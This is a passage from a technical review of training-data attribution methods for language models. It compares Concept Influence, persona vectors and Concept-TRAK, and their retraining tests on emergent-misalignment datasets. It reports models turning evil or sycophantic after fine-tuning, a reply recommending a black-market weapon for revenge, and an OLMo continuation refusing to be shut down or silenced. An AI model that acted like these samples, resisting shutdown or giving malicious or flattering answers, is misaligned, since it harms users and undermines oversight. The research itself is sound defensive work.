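More seriously, the third step replaces an estimate of what training would change with a comparison of what two texts activate. Suppose a malicious answer activates a representation of malice at layer $\ell$, but the layers above don't use it to predict the next token. Then $g$ would have no component along $v$ and training would not change the concept reading, but the projection difference could still be large.

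The score also depends on which answer $y'$ the model happens to generate. Suppose the model would give a slanted answer to a survey question half the time. A slanted training answer then gets a score near zero when the sampled $y'$ is also slanted and a high score when $y'$ is ordinary. Averaging over several samples would reduce this noise but require generating more text.

The fourth step drops $y'$, which leaves the vector filter, $v \cdot a_\ell(x, y)$. Suppose one training answer has a malice reading of 5, and the model's own answer has a reading of 4.8. A second training answer has a reading of 3, and the model's own answer has a reading of −1. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher. Projection difference scores the two at 0.2 and 4, so it ranks the second higher. That order seems right, because the first answer would teach the model little that it doesn't already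 do.

Subtracting $y'$ also removes much of the effect of the topic. For example, a question about a massacre may raise the malice reading of any answer, even a careful one. The fourth step does no harm if the model's own answers all have about the same reading, since subtracting a constant doesn't change a ranking. Similar readings are more likely for malice, which an ordinary assistant rarely shows, than for flattery, which it may show often.

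### Persona vectors

Projection difference comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025), which finds activation directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes how to extract these directions and applies a version of the procedure.

The method starts from a description of the trait. One set of instructions tells the model to show the trait, and another tells it to do the opposite. The model answers 20 questions under five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass both thresholds count. The persona vector is the difference of means described earlier, with activations averaged over the tokens of each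 answer.

The model generates the examples, so nobody has to collect and label texts. The filter matters because a model often fails to follow the instruction. If half of the supposedly evil answers were polite, the vector would be shorter and more of it would be noise.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the main result of *Persona Vectors* as a strong correlation between how training data project onto these vectors and how the model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model provides one change in behaviour, so such a correlation tests whether the method can tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one. It is a weaker test of the scores for single examples, because random variation in the $y'$ the model generates largely averages out over thousands of examples but may throw any one score far off.

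A correlation also gives little information about the size of an effect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) forecast the effect of a whole dataset. They average the activations it produces in the model before fine-tuning, then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The datasets looked unrelated to the preferences they induced, and both people and language models had screened them for hints of those preferences.

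| Target preference (Qwen3-14B) | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close, the one for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. Even the close forecasts are weak evidence that the method can predict the size of a change, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. Ordinary training data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general. An average of the dataset's activations can't predict a change that has little to do with the dataset's contents.

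Both this method and projection difference use activations from the model before fine-tuning, so they can make a forecast before training. Concept Influence uses the fine-tuned model, and the derivation of the low-compute scores doesn't account for this change. After fine-tuning, the model's own answers resemble the training answers, so the differences between them would shrink.

There is some evidence that measurements from the earlier model are good enough. Xiao and Aranguri compared the activations of harmful responses before and after a later stage of training and found cosine similarities between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from checkpoints during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, which still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits.

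### What the shortcuts save

Kowal and colleagues also timed the two activation-based scores on the same 1,000 examples as the gradient methods. The gradient methods' times again exclude estimating the curvature, which the activation-based scores don't need.

| Method | Work for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | Forward and backward pass | 1,161 s |
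| Concept Influence | Forward and backward pass | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | Generating an answer, then reading two answers | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Reading one answer | 57 s |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter, 39 hours with projection difference and two weeks with Concept Influence. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mostly because the model has to generate its own answers. The saving grows with the number of concepts, because an investigator can store one activation per answer and take its dot product with as many directions as needed. Storing full training gradients instead would take far more space.

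If the shortcuts are good approximations, their scores should also agree with those of Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues found that, in almost every comparison, the three methods that use $v$ agree with one another more than the two shortcuts agree with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical advice dataset, where the similarity was weaker. These results support the derivation less than they seem to, because methods that share a direction may rank similar texts highly even if $M$ is far from the identity.

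### Preference pairs

Comparing activations is better justified when the training data already contain two responses to each prompt. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example consists of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri represent each example by the difference $d$ between the mean activations of the two responses, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.

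They represented the behaviour under investigation by a second difference, $b$. To compute it, they ran the model's responses from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model, then subtracted the activation of the earlier response from that of the later one. They studied the open model OLMo 2, which had started to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction such as a word limit. They averaged $b$ over 150 prompts and ranked the training pairs by the cosine between $b$ and $d$.

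A simplified model of preference training shows why this could work. Suppose a linear function $u \cdot a$ scores every response, and training changes only $u$. The usual loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(u \cdot d)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and its gradient with respect to $u$ is $-(1 - \sigma(u \cdot d))\,d$. A training step therefore moves $u$ along $d$, which changes the score of the new response relative to the old one by a positive multiple of $b \cdot d$. Here, comparing activations matches computing the gradient, apart from the factor $1 - \sigma(u \cdot d)$, which is small for pairs the model already ranks correctly.

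A real DPO run changes the activations too, so the argument doesn't apply exactly. The cosine also doesn't depend on how much the two responses differ. If $b$ points along $(1, 0)$, a pair with $d = (0.1, 0)$ has a cosine of 1, while a pair with $d = (3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6, although its projection onto $b$ is 30 times as large.

Scoring all 378,341 pairs by comparing activations took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 128 hours for LESS, a gradient method that compresses gradients to save memory. Whether LESS or the activation method found pairs that were more harmful depended on how many pairs Xiao and Aranguri removed before retraining.

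### Activations as a route to outputs

Some methods use activations but still explain an output. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's loss on a test text to training data. It uses activations because simulating the effect of training in activation space takes less compute than computing gradients for billions of parameters.

Their method assigns the training examples to many random, overlapping subsets. For each subset, it trains a small operator that reads the frozen model's activations and shifts its next-token predictions. Each operator is trained to improve predictions on its own subset while leaving predictions on other texts mostly unchanged, which is meant to imitate further training on that subset. A third term in the objective encourages the effects of different examples to be additive.

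To explain a test text, STRIDE applies each operator and records how far the loss falls. It looks for the smallest set of influential examples that accounts for these measurements. Suppose that the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6} lower the loss by 2, 2 and 0. Giving example 3 an influence of 2 and every other example 0 accounts for all three measurements. Giving examples 2 and 4 an influence of 2 each would also work, but STRIDE chooses the first solution because its total influence is lower. Choosing solutions this way makes the problem solvable when there are far more examples than subsets. The largest experiment had about 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets.

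Dagli and colleagues tested the scores against models they trained on 256 subsets of the pretraining data. For each test text, they added up the scores to predict each subset's effect, then correlated these predictions with the models' losses. STRIDE reached correlations of 0.16 to 0.18 for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, which was higher than any competing method but still low. The strongest competitor was AirRep, which learns a representation of texts for attribution. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an extrapolated 116 hours for AirRep. AirRep was more accurate than STRIDE on two of four fine-tuning datasets.

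Replacing the loss in STRIDE with a malice reading wouldn't turn it into a method for concepts. STRIDE's operators change the predictions computed from the activations but not the activations themselves, so the reading would be the same for every subset and every training example would score 0.

One of the paper's examples shows that using activations changes little about what an output target explains. Given the beginning of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, OLMo-2-7B continued that it would not be silenced or stopped. STRIDE ranked a text on how federal contractors should prepare for a government shutdown among the most influential training data. That text may well have made the continuation more likely, but it seems an unlikely source of defiance.

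*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the influence formula. It represents each text with two vectors from one layer, the activation at the last token of the prompt and the loss gradient at the first token of the response. It concatenates them and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the corresponding vector for an undesirable response. The gradient half depends on the response the investigator wants to explain, so the target is again an output.

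The activation half restores some of the information about input similarity that $M = I$ discards. However, the dot product of two joined vectors adds the dot products of their halves, whereas the influence formula for a single layer multiplies those dot products. Item B's input has nothing in common with the query's, so the product is 0, but the sum can still be large because of the gradient half.

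Li and colleagues tested the method by mixing a small set of harmful examples into ordinary instructions and fine-tuning on the mixture. On Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS. Harmful requests differ so much from ordinary instructions that the activation half might find many of them without information about what the model learned from them.

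## Does an internal target make attribution independent of wording?

The main complaint about output targets is that they favour training examples that share words with the query. An internal target removes one way the query's wording can affect the ranking, but others remain, and experiments have measured them only indirectly.

### How closely output targets follow words

Early evidence comes from fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on encyclopedia sentences with a name blanked out. As queries, they used facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted a training sentence as correct if it expressed the same fact as the query. They compared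 attribution methods with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank. A query counts for 100 points if the first correct sentence is ranked first, 50 if it is ranked second, 33 if it is ranked third, and so on. BM25 averaged 77.6. TracIn, which adds up dot products of loss gradients from several points in training, averaged 48.6 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 62.4 with checkpoints from pretraining. The best combination of gradients and activations averaged 67.7. The attribution methods scored lower than BM25 even though they only had to rank a few hundred candidates, which included every correct sentence.

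This result shows that word search is good at finding sentences that express a fact. It isn't quite evidence that gradients track shared words, because a method that only did that should have done about as well as BM25. Better evidence is that TracIn worked best with only the gradient of the embedding layer, which stores one vector per token. A token's vector gets no gradient from a text in which the token doesn't appear, so the embedding gradients of two texts can match only through tokens they share. These gradients do carry some context, as Akyürek and colleagues point out, because they pass back through the whole model first.

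They also built a dataset of invented facts, in which each entity had four names, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity", and each relation had several phrasings. TracIn scored 100 on it and BM25 scored 87.7, so gradients can evidently connect statements with different wording. But a model may partly know a real fact before fine-tuning, which leaves little gradient to trace. Invented facts avoid this problem too, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the wording.

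Both kinds of method have trouble with rephrased facts. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply after paraphrasing, and that TracIn missed training examples that supported a fact but asked about it differently. BM25 also ignores whether a text agrees with the query. For the claim that Alloy Digital's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second result gave the figure as over 95 million.

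In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found a similar mixture in influence functions. For a query that completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", training texts had high influence if they contained the two phrases in that order and almost none if the order was reversed. But when the researchers translated English queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English training texts again, those texts still had influence in larger models, though almost none in the smallest, which had 810 million parameters. A translation shares hardly any words with the original, so an output target doesn't have to follow wording. How far it does seems to depend on how the model represents the text.

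Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 queries, once by word search with BM25 and once by influence with EK-FAC. On OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average, while unrelated rankings would share 0.1. Shared words therefore predict influence far better than chance, but most of the top documents differ. The overlap varied widely, from almost complete on some queries to none on others.

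Without the Hessian, only 1 document in 100 was the same. Anders and colleagues take this to mean that better influence estimates agree more with word similarity. If so, attribution with output targets will still depend on wording even with better approximations. This dependence may not be an error, because training on texts with the same words can make the query more likely.

It is harder to tell whether the top-ranked examples have the property that interests the investigator. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) study this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a whole corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model passes a test of that pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the sentences the second model didn't see. They found that the top-ranked examples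 are relevant on average but don't always contain the target property, and that the kind of relevance varies with the setting.

An attribution method may be right to flag a training example that lacks the property. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models still learned to accept such phrases from related constructions. Those related constructions should get a high influence score.

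Their experiments also reduce the effect of wording while keeping an output target. They score a training example by its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The influence that comes from the shared words largely cancels. To do the same for malice, an investigator would need two replies that differ only in whether they are malicious, which is much harder to arrange than a change of pronoun.

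### The routes that remain

With an internal target, attribution still depends on the query's wording, through the Jacobian, and on the training example's wording, through its own Jacobian and loss gradient. If two survey answers make the same false claim, one in stock phrases and the other in unusual ones, the model predicts the stock phrases more easily, so their loss gradient is smaller. The two answers can then score very differently for malice, although a reader would find them equally malicious.

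The single-layer model from earlier shows how much the query's wording can matter. Let the top row of $W$ be $(1, 0.5)$. The original query has the input $(1, 0)$, so its concept reading is 1. A paraphrase with the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ has the same reading, $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$. With $H$ as the identity, a training item's score is still $-(v \cdot g)(x_q \cdot x)$.

| Training item | Input $x$ | Loss gradient $g$ | Score for the original query | Score for the paraphrase |
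|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0 | 1.6 |

The ranking reverses, although the concept direction and the reading are the same for both wordings. Equal readings mean that the model represents the two texts as equally malicious, but it may compute those readings with different parameters, and the attribution score depends on the parameters.

Paraphrases probably have more similar representations in the middle layers of a large language model than in the lowest layers, which are closer to the tokens. An internal target excludes the layers above the one where it is measured but includes the lowest layers, so it may remove some of the dependence on wording that comes from the upper layers but not the dependence that comes from the lowest ones.

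Projection difference and the vector filter don't use the query, so rewording it can't change their rankings. The rankings still depend on how the training answers are phrased, because phrasing affects the activations used to compute both scores.

### Which topics explain the reply about revenge?

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the benefit of an internal target with the reply that recommended a black-market weapon. To avoid relying on a few hand-picked examples, they also group the survey answers by topic, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. An answer belongs to a feature's group if it activates the feature above a threshold. They then compare the total influence of each group under the two targets.

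With ordinary influence functions, the top groups were about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they were about historical oppression and slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and criticism of society, and almost all of these groups' influence came from slanted answers.

Shared vocabulary explains only part of the contrast. Legal terms plausibly match the reply's remarks on privacy and free speech, but the reply contains nothing about food or tax. The food and tax groups may have ranked highly because of tone or sentence structure, or because the influence estimates are noisy.

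The autoencoder came from a Gemma model, but the fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's features therefore describe the topics Gemma distinguishes in the survey answers, not the representations Qwen used to produce the reply. This is reasonable for sorting texts by topic, and it also keeps the groups independent of the malice direction under test. But a group labelled "criminality" doesn't show that Qwen's representation of crime had any causal effect.

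Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions. This ratio has little meaning because the two scores have different units, with the first measuring a change in a projection and the second a change in a loss. Doubling the length of $v$ would double the ratio without changing either ranking.

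Their experiment with whole groups is stronger evidence than a single query, which can't establish a general pattern. They removed the most influential groups until they had cut at least a chosen share of the survey answers, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again on the rest. Removing the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

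The groups help explain the difference. The top fifth of groups under Concept Influence covered about 70% of the survey answers, compared with about 50% under ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence also picked out slanted answers more precisely, but mainly after half of the data had been removed. Since half of the answers were slanted, a perfect ranking would have placed all of them in that first half. The internal target's advantage in this experiment therefore came less from its very top groups, which the revenge example shows, than from the slanted answers that ordinary influence functions ranked low.

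These results support the claim that an internal target finds topics with more effect on malice. They don't show that wording is the reason, because Concept Influence also leaves out the layers above the one where the concept is read and weights the reply's tokens differently.

The correlations between methods give indirect evidence about the effect of wording. The vector filter's ranking is the same for every query, so if Concept Influence's ranking agreed with it perfectly, the query's wording couldn't affect that ranking either. Methods that share $v$ tend to agree, but far from perfectly, and the differences could come from the query's wording or from useful information in the gradients.

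### Subtracting one prompt from another

A concept is easier to separate from its surroundings in image generation. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, consider a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu. The character's owner wants to know which training images taught the model to draw Pikachu. TRAK, with the whole image as its target, retrieves other pencil drawings, while Concept-TRAK retrieves pictures of Pikachu.

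The method applies to diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise that someone has added to an image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c)$ be the noise that the model predicts in a noisy image $x_t$ under the prompt $c$, here "pencil drawing of Pikachu". Let $c_-$ be the prompt without the concept, "pencil drawing". Running the model on the same noisy image with both prompts gives the guidance difference

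$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-).$$

The shared pencil style affects both predictions, so most of it cancels, and $\delta$ mainly contains the change that "Pikachu" makes. The measurement function is then

$$\varphi(\theta) = \left\| \mathrm{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) + \lambda\delta\right] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) \right\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the term in brackets stays fixed when we take the gradient. The gradient works out as $-2\lambda J^{\top}\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the predicted noise. This has the same form as the gradient in Concept Influence, $J_q^{\top} v$, with $\delta$ in place of the concept direction.

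Concept Influence uses the same $v$ for every query, whereas Park and colleagues compute a new $\delta$ for each noisy image. Also, $v$ lies in a hidden layer, but $\delta$ lies in the predicted noise, which is the model's output, so Concept-TRAK credits every layer of the network. Concept-TRAK shows that an investigator can isolate a concept without reading it from hidden activations, provided that a second prompt removes the concept and changes nothing else.

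The choice of noisy images determines how general the attribution is. Local attribution starts from the same noise that produced a particular picture, so for a picture of a dog that looks like a bulldog, it retrieves images of bulldogs. Global attribution starts from fresh noise each time and retrieves the training images behind the general concept of a dog.

In a controlled test, Park and colleagues trained a model on images of blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. They then asked the model for red triangles and traced the shape and the colour separately. Of the ten top-ranked training images, 80% had the right shape when Concept-TRAK traced the shape, and 90% had the right colour when it traced the colour. Two methods with whole-image targets, DAS and D-TRAK, scored 100% for shape and 0% for colour.

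Those zeros are less serious than they look, because a whole-image target gives one ranking for both questions and no training image is both red and a triangle. Each image in the top ten can match the shape or the colour but not both, so the average can't exceed 50%, which DAS and D-TRAK both reached. A second test used photographs of faces, with no smiling man in glasses in the training data. Each training image could match at most two of the three attributes, so a single ranking could score at most 67%. DAS reached that limit, while Concept-TRAK scored 97%. When the training data did include smiling men in glasses, DAS scored 96% and Concept-TRAK 92%.

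These experiments show that one ranking of the training data isn't enough to attribute each of several concepts in the same image. Similarly, the reply about revenge is malicious, refers to the law and reads like an advertisement, but an output target gives a single ranking for all three qualities.

Averaging can also separate them. Park and colleagues generated 256 images for each concept, varied everything else at random and averaged the gradients of the ordinary targets. With this averaging, DAS and D-TRAK scored 100% on the faces, the same as Concept-TRAK. On the coloured shapes, D-TRAK scored 100% and Concept-TRAK 95%. On the Attribution by Customization benchmark, which tests whether a method can find the example images used to teach a model a new concept, the three methods scored between 89% and 91%.

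But averaging removes only what varies between images, and for prompts such as "cat in the style of graffiti art", all 256 images had the same style. The top-ranked images under DAS and D-TRAK matched the style 92.5% of the time and never contained the animal. Concept-TRAK scored 95% for the style and 100% for the animal.

In the language-model comparison, Kowal and colleagues averaged at most five replies, which could cancel little of the accidental wording in their output target. Averaging several hundred malicious replies on different subjects might cancel much more of it. But if the fine-tuned model always writes its malicious replies in the tone of an advertisement, no amount of averaging would remove that tone.

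Much of Concept-TRAK's improvement over TRAK also comes from changes other than the concept target. On 48 samples from the customization benchmark, TRAK found 4% of the example images, and adding the concept target raised this to 26%. A different training loss then raised it to 34%, and a less random way of adding noise raised it to 56%. Scaling the gradients so that no noise level dominated raised it to 96%, the largest single increase. Because the new loss isn't the one used to train the model, the scores no longer strictly estimate the effect of giving an image more weight in training.

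Most of these tests check whether the retrieved images contain the concept, not whether they caused the model to learn it. In the customization benchmark, Park and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and used the example images to train only the vector for a new word. The examples did give the new word its meaning, but they did not change the parameters whose gradients the method compares.

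Park and colleagues' results for jaguars illustrate the difference between training images that contain a concept and those that caused the model to learn it. For generated pictures of ordinary cats, 92.5% of the top-ranked images contained a cat. For jaguars, only about 19% contained a jaguar, and some of the others showed tigers. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about jaguars partly from similar animals. If so, the tiger images are correct attributions that the benchmark counts as mistakes.

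### Do concept readings survive rewording?

An internal target can be independent of wording only if the concept reading is also independent of it. If a malice feature activated on one description of a crime but not on an equivalent one, attribution would still depend on wording.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this for dictionary features. They collected 15 texts that activate a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar texts, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. They gave the language model only the texts, not a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

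They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, most responded to more than half of the new texts that should have activated them, but 82 (about one in sixteen) responded to at most half, and 23 to at most a fifth.

The new texts might have been bad examples. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, next to texts that did activate it. People judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the feature.

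The true failure rate in this autoencoder could be higher. Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with, dropping those that rarely activated and those that stopped responding when the text around the activating word was shortened. A feature that needs a long context, as one for malice often might, is more likely to have been dropped. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger, so a more detailed dictionary may give less reliable readings.

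One known cause is feature absorption. An autoencoder learns to use as few features as possible, so a general feature such as "math" may stay inactive when a narrower one such as "algebra" is active. Similarly, a malice feature could stay inactive for a reply about fraud because a fraud feature is active instead. Every training example would then score 0 for that reply. The investigator would get a ranking for some malicious replies and none for others, depending on how the autoencoder divided the concept.

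A projection on a steering vector has no threshold, so it can't drop out like this. It can still vary with wording, for example if the answers used to compute the vector all express malice in the same melodramatic style.

The sensitivity test uses new texts that share a feature's theme but may describe different things, so they aren't strict paraphrases. For example, one feature in the paper responds to mentions of watermelon, and the generated texts mention the fruit in new situations. For attribution, a more relevant test would reword a malicious reply without changing its meaning and compare the readings.

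### Comparing rankings across paraphrases

Even stable readings wouldn't show that attribution is independent of wording, as the example with items A and B shows. To test this directly, an investigator could write several versions of the same malicious reply, rank the training data for each version, and measure how well the rankings agree. Doing this with both targets would show whether the internal one is less sensitive to wording. Both should use only the parameters up to the layer where the reading is taken, since otherwise the difference could come from the later layers, which the internal target leaves out.

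High agreement between paraphrases would not be enough. The vector filter would agree perfectly because it ignores the query, and a method that always ranks long training examples first would produce nearly the same ranking each time. The test therefore needs a second comparison that removes the malice but keeps most of the words, for instance by changing advice to threaten someone into advice against it. A good method would give similar rankings for paraphrases and a clearly different one for the harmless version.

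Kowal and colleagues don't report this test for Concept Influence. Their comparison of the top reply with the top five replies comes closest, but it varies the number of replies and doesn't hold the meaning fixed.

For output targets, Grosse and colleagues ran a small version of the test by translating queries, which changes every word but keeps the meaning. They scored only the training texts that ranked highest for the English query, so their results can't show whether other texts would rank above those for the Korean query.

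Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, ran a larger experiment with loss gradients. They took 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a small OLMo model and had another language model paraphrase them. For example, "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?", and the answer was reworded in the same way. They compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of five training examples that shared many of its words, including the original. The original had the most similar gradient for 99.3% of the paraphrases.

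Attribution with an output target can still work after a thorough change of wording, at least when the method only has to pick the original out of five candidates. This is easier than keeping a whole ranking stable. The other four candidates shared words with the paraphrase but generally had different content, so a method could reject them on topic alone.

But when Hinterleitner and colleagues paraphrased only the prompt and let the fine-tuned model write a new answer, the original came first just 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Using only part of the network helped a little, and the best type of component averaged about 26%.

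It isn't clear that the original should have come first. If the model's new answer differs in content, other training examples may have contributed more to it. A model also tends to give its own answers a high probability, so their loss gradients may contain little information about where the answers came from. An internal target would avoid this second problem because it doesn't use the loss on the query. That could be an advantage for Concept Influence, whose query inputs are the model's own replies.

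## Does removing the top-ranked data change how the model behaves?

An investigator who has ranked the slanted survey answers for malice can test the ranking by deleting the top answers and fine-tuning the original model again on the rest. The investigator can then repeat the malice reading on the old reply about revenge, since Concept Influence tries to predict that reading. The investigator can also ask the new model questions and have a judge, usually another language model, score its answers.

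Judging the answers is the stronger test, because deleting data can lower the reading without improving the answers. Suppose the direction measures melodrama rather than malice. Deleting the most melodramatic survey answers would lower the reading, but the new model might still recommend a black-market weapon in calmer prose. The reading could also fall without the answers improving if the direction measured malice perfectly but had little effect on the layers above.

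If the model's answers don't improve, the fault could lie in the direction, the influence estimate or the link between reading and output, so it helps to report the reading as well. Better answers don't prove that the attribution was right either, because deleting every malicious-sounding survey answer would probably also produce a milder model. A retraining check is therefore most informative alongside two controls, one that deletes random examples and one that deletes whatever a text classifier flags as harmful.

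### Four datasets of bad answers

Kowal and colleagues ran retraining checks on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Besides the survey answers, they used medical advice, code and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each dataset was half ordinary and half bad. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The ordinary answer for the total is 72, and the bad answer is 144, which comes from doubling 48 instead of halving it.

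The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B for one pass through each dataset with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They then deleted the top-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. They also deleted the bottom-ranked examples, which should make the model worse. A judge scored the models' responses from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

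| Model and trait | Result of the retraining checks |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection difference and the vector filter beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept Influence and projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
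| Llama, evil | The three methods that use a concept direction beat ordinary influence functions. |
| Llama, sycophancy | The same three methods won again, and the vector filter did especially well on opinions and medical advice. |

The two activation-based shortcuts worked worst on GSM8K, where the wrong answers are not obviously malicious. The vector filter sometimes found none of them. Projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient methods. Bad medical advice and slanted opinions are more like the malicious answers that the judge is used to detect, so comparing activations is often enough to find them.

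Projection difference may do well on sycophancy because Qwen already scored about 5 for it before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues suggest that in that case, subtracting the model's own answer helps find the examples that would increase the trait.

Fine-tuning Qwen on the whole insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while fine-tuning on a small top-ranked subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. But half of the whole dataset is secure code, which may have counteracted the insecure half. Fine-tuning on a random sample of the insecure half would show how much of the increase comes from the ranking and how much from leaving out the secure code.

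According to the abstract, Concept Influence and its approximations achieve "comparable performance" to classical influence functions, but according to the results section, Concept Influence outperforms them "across all domains and traits". The second claim can't be true of every combination, because insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so there was none to remove. The abstract's wording also better fits the paper's experiment on ordinary conversations, where neither method was ahead throughout.

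### What a text classifier can already find

When half of a dataset is bad, a method can do well just by telling bad examples from ordinary ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ruled this out by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples that all gave wrong or unsafe career advice. They trained 12 models for each condition, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data.

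About 45% of the fine-tuned model's responses were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Deleting the fifth rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, made no significant difference. Influence scores evidently contain information about the bad examples that WildGuard's ratings lack, although a drop of 5 percentage points is modest.

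When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the WildGuard classifier ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence scores. Deleting data by either ranking could then substantially change the misalignment rate. Kowal and colleagues also used datasets with this equal mix, and their text describes no comparison with a classifier or random deletion. Their results show that an internal target can be used to find harmful data, but a classifier might have found it too.

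Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores work best on the model that computed them. If the scores only reflected how harmful a text is, it shouldn't matter which model they came from.

Their measurement function was an output target. For each evaluation question, they sampled ten responses from the misaligned model, had a judge score them, and subtracted the question's average score from each. They weighted each response's gradient by the resulting difference, so aligned and misaligned responses counted in opposite directions. This should cancel much of the influence of shared wording, like the comparison of correct and incorrect sentences in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments. Kowal and colleagues tested ordinary influence functions without this contrast, using only the most malicious responses. Concept Influence might have a smaller advantage, or none, over an output target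 that includes the contrast.

Kowal and colleagues took their query responses from the same evaluation that measured the trait, so their rankings may partly fit those particular questions. Paulo and colleagues checked this for their own method by computing influence from half of the evaluation questions. Deletion worked as well as before, but they still measured misalignment on all the questions, including that half.

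### Ordinary conversations

People who fine-tune a model rarely know that half of their data is bad, so Kowal and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They used the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, in which about 2–3% of the data is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, a model with little training in following instructions, and used the MTBench benchmark to measure how well it followed instructions.

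| Training data | Evil score | MTBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5% that the vector filter ranked safest | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter gave the best overall results. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when more than 10% of the data was kept. When very little was kept, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the error bars.

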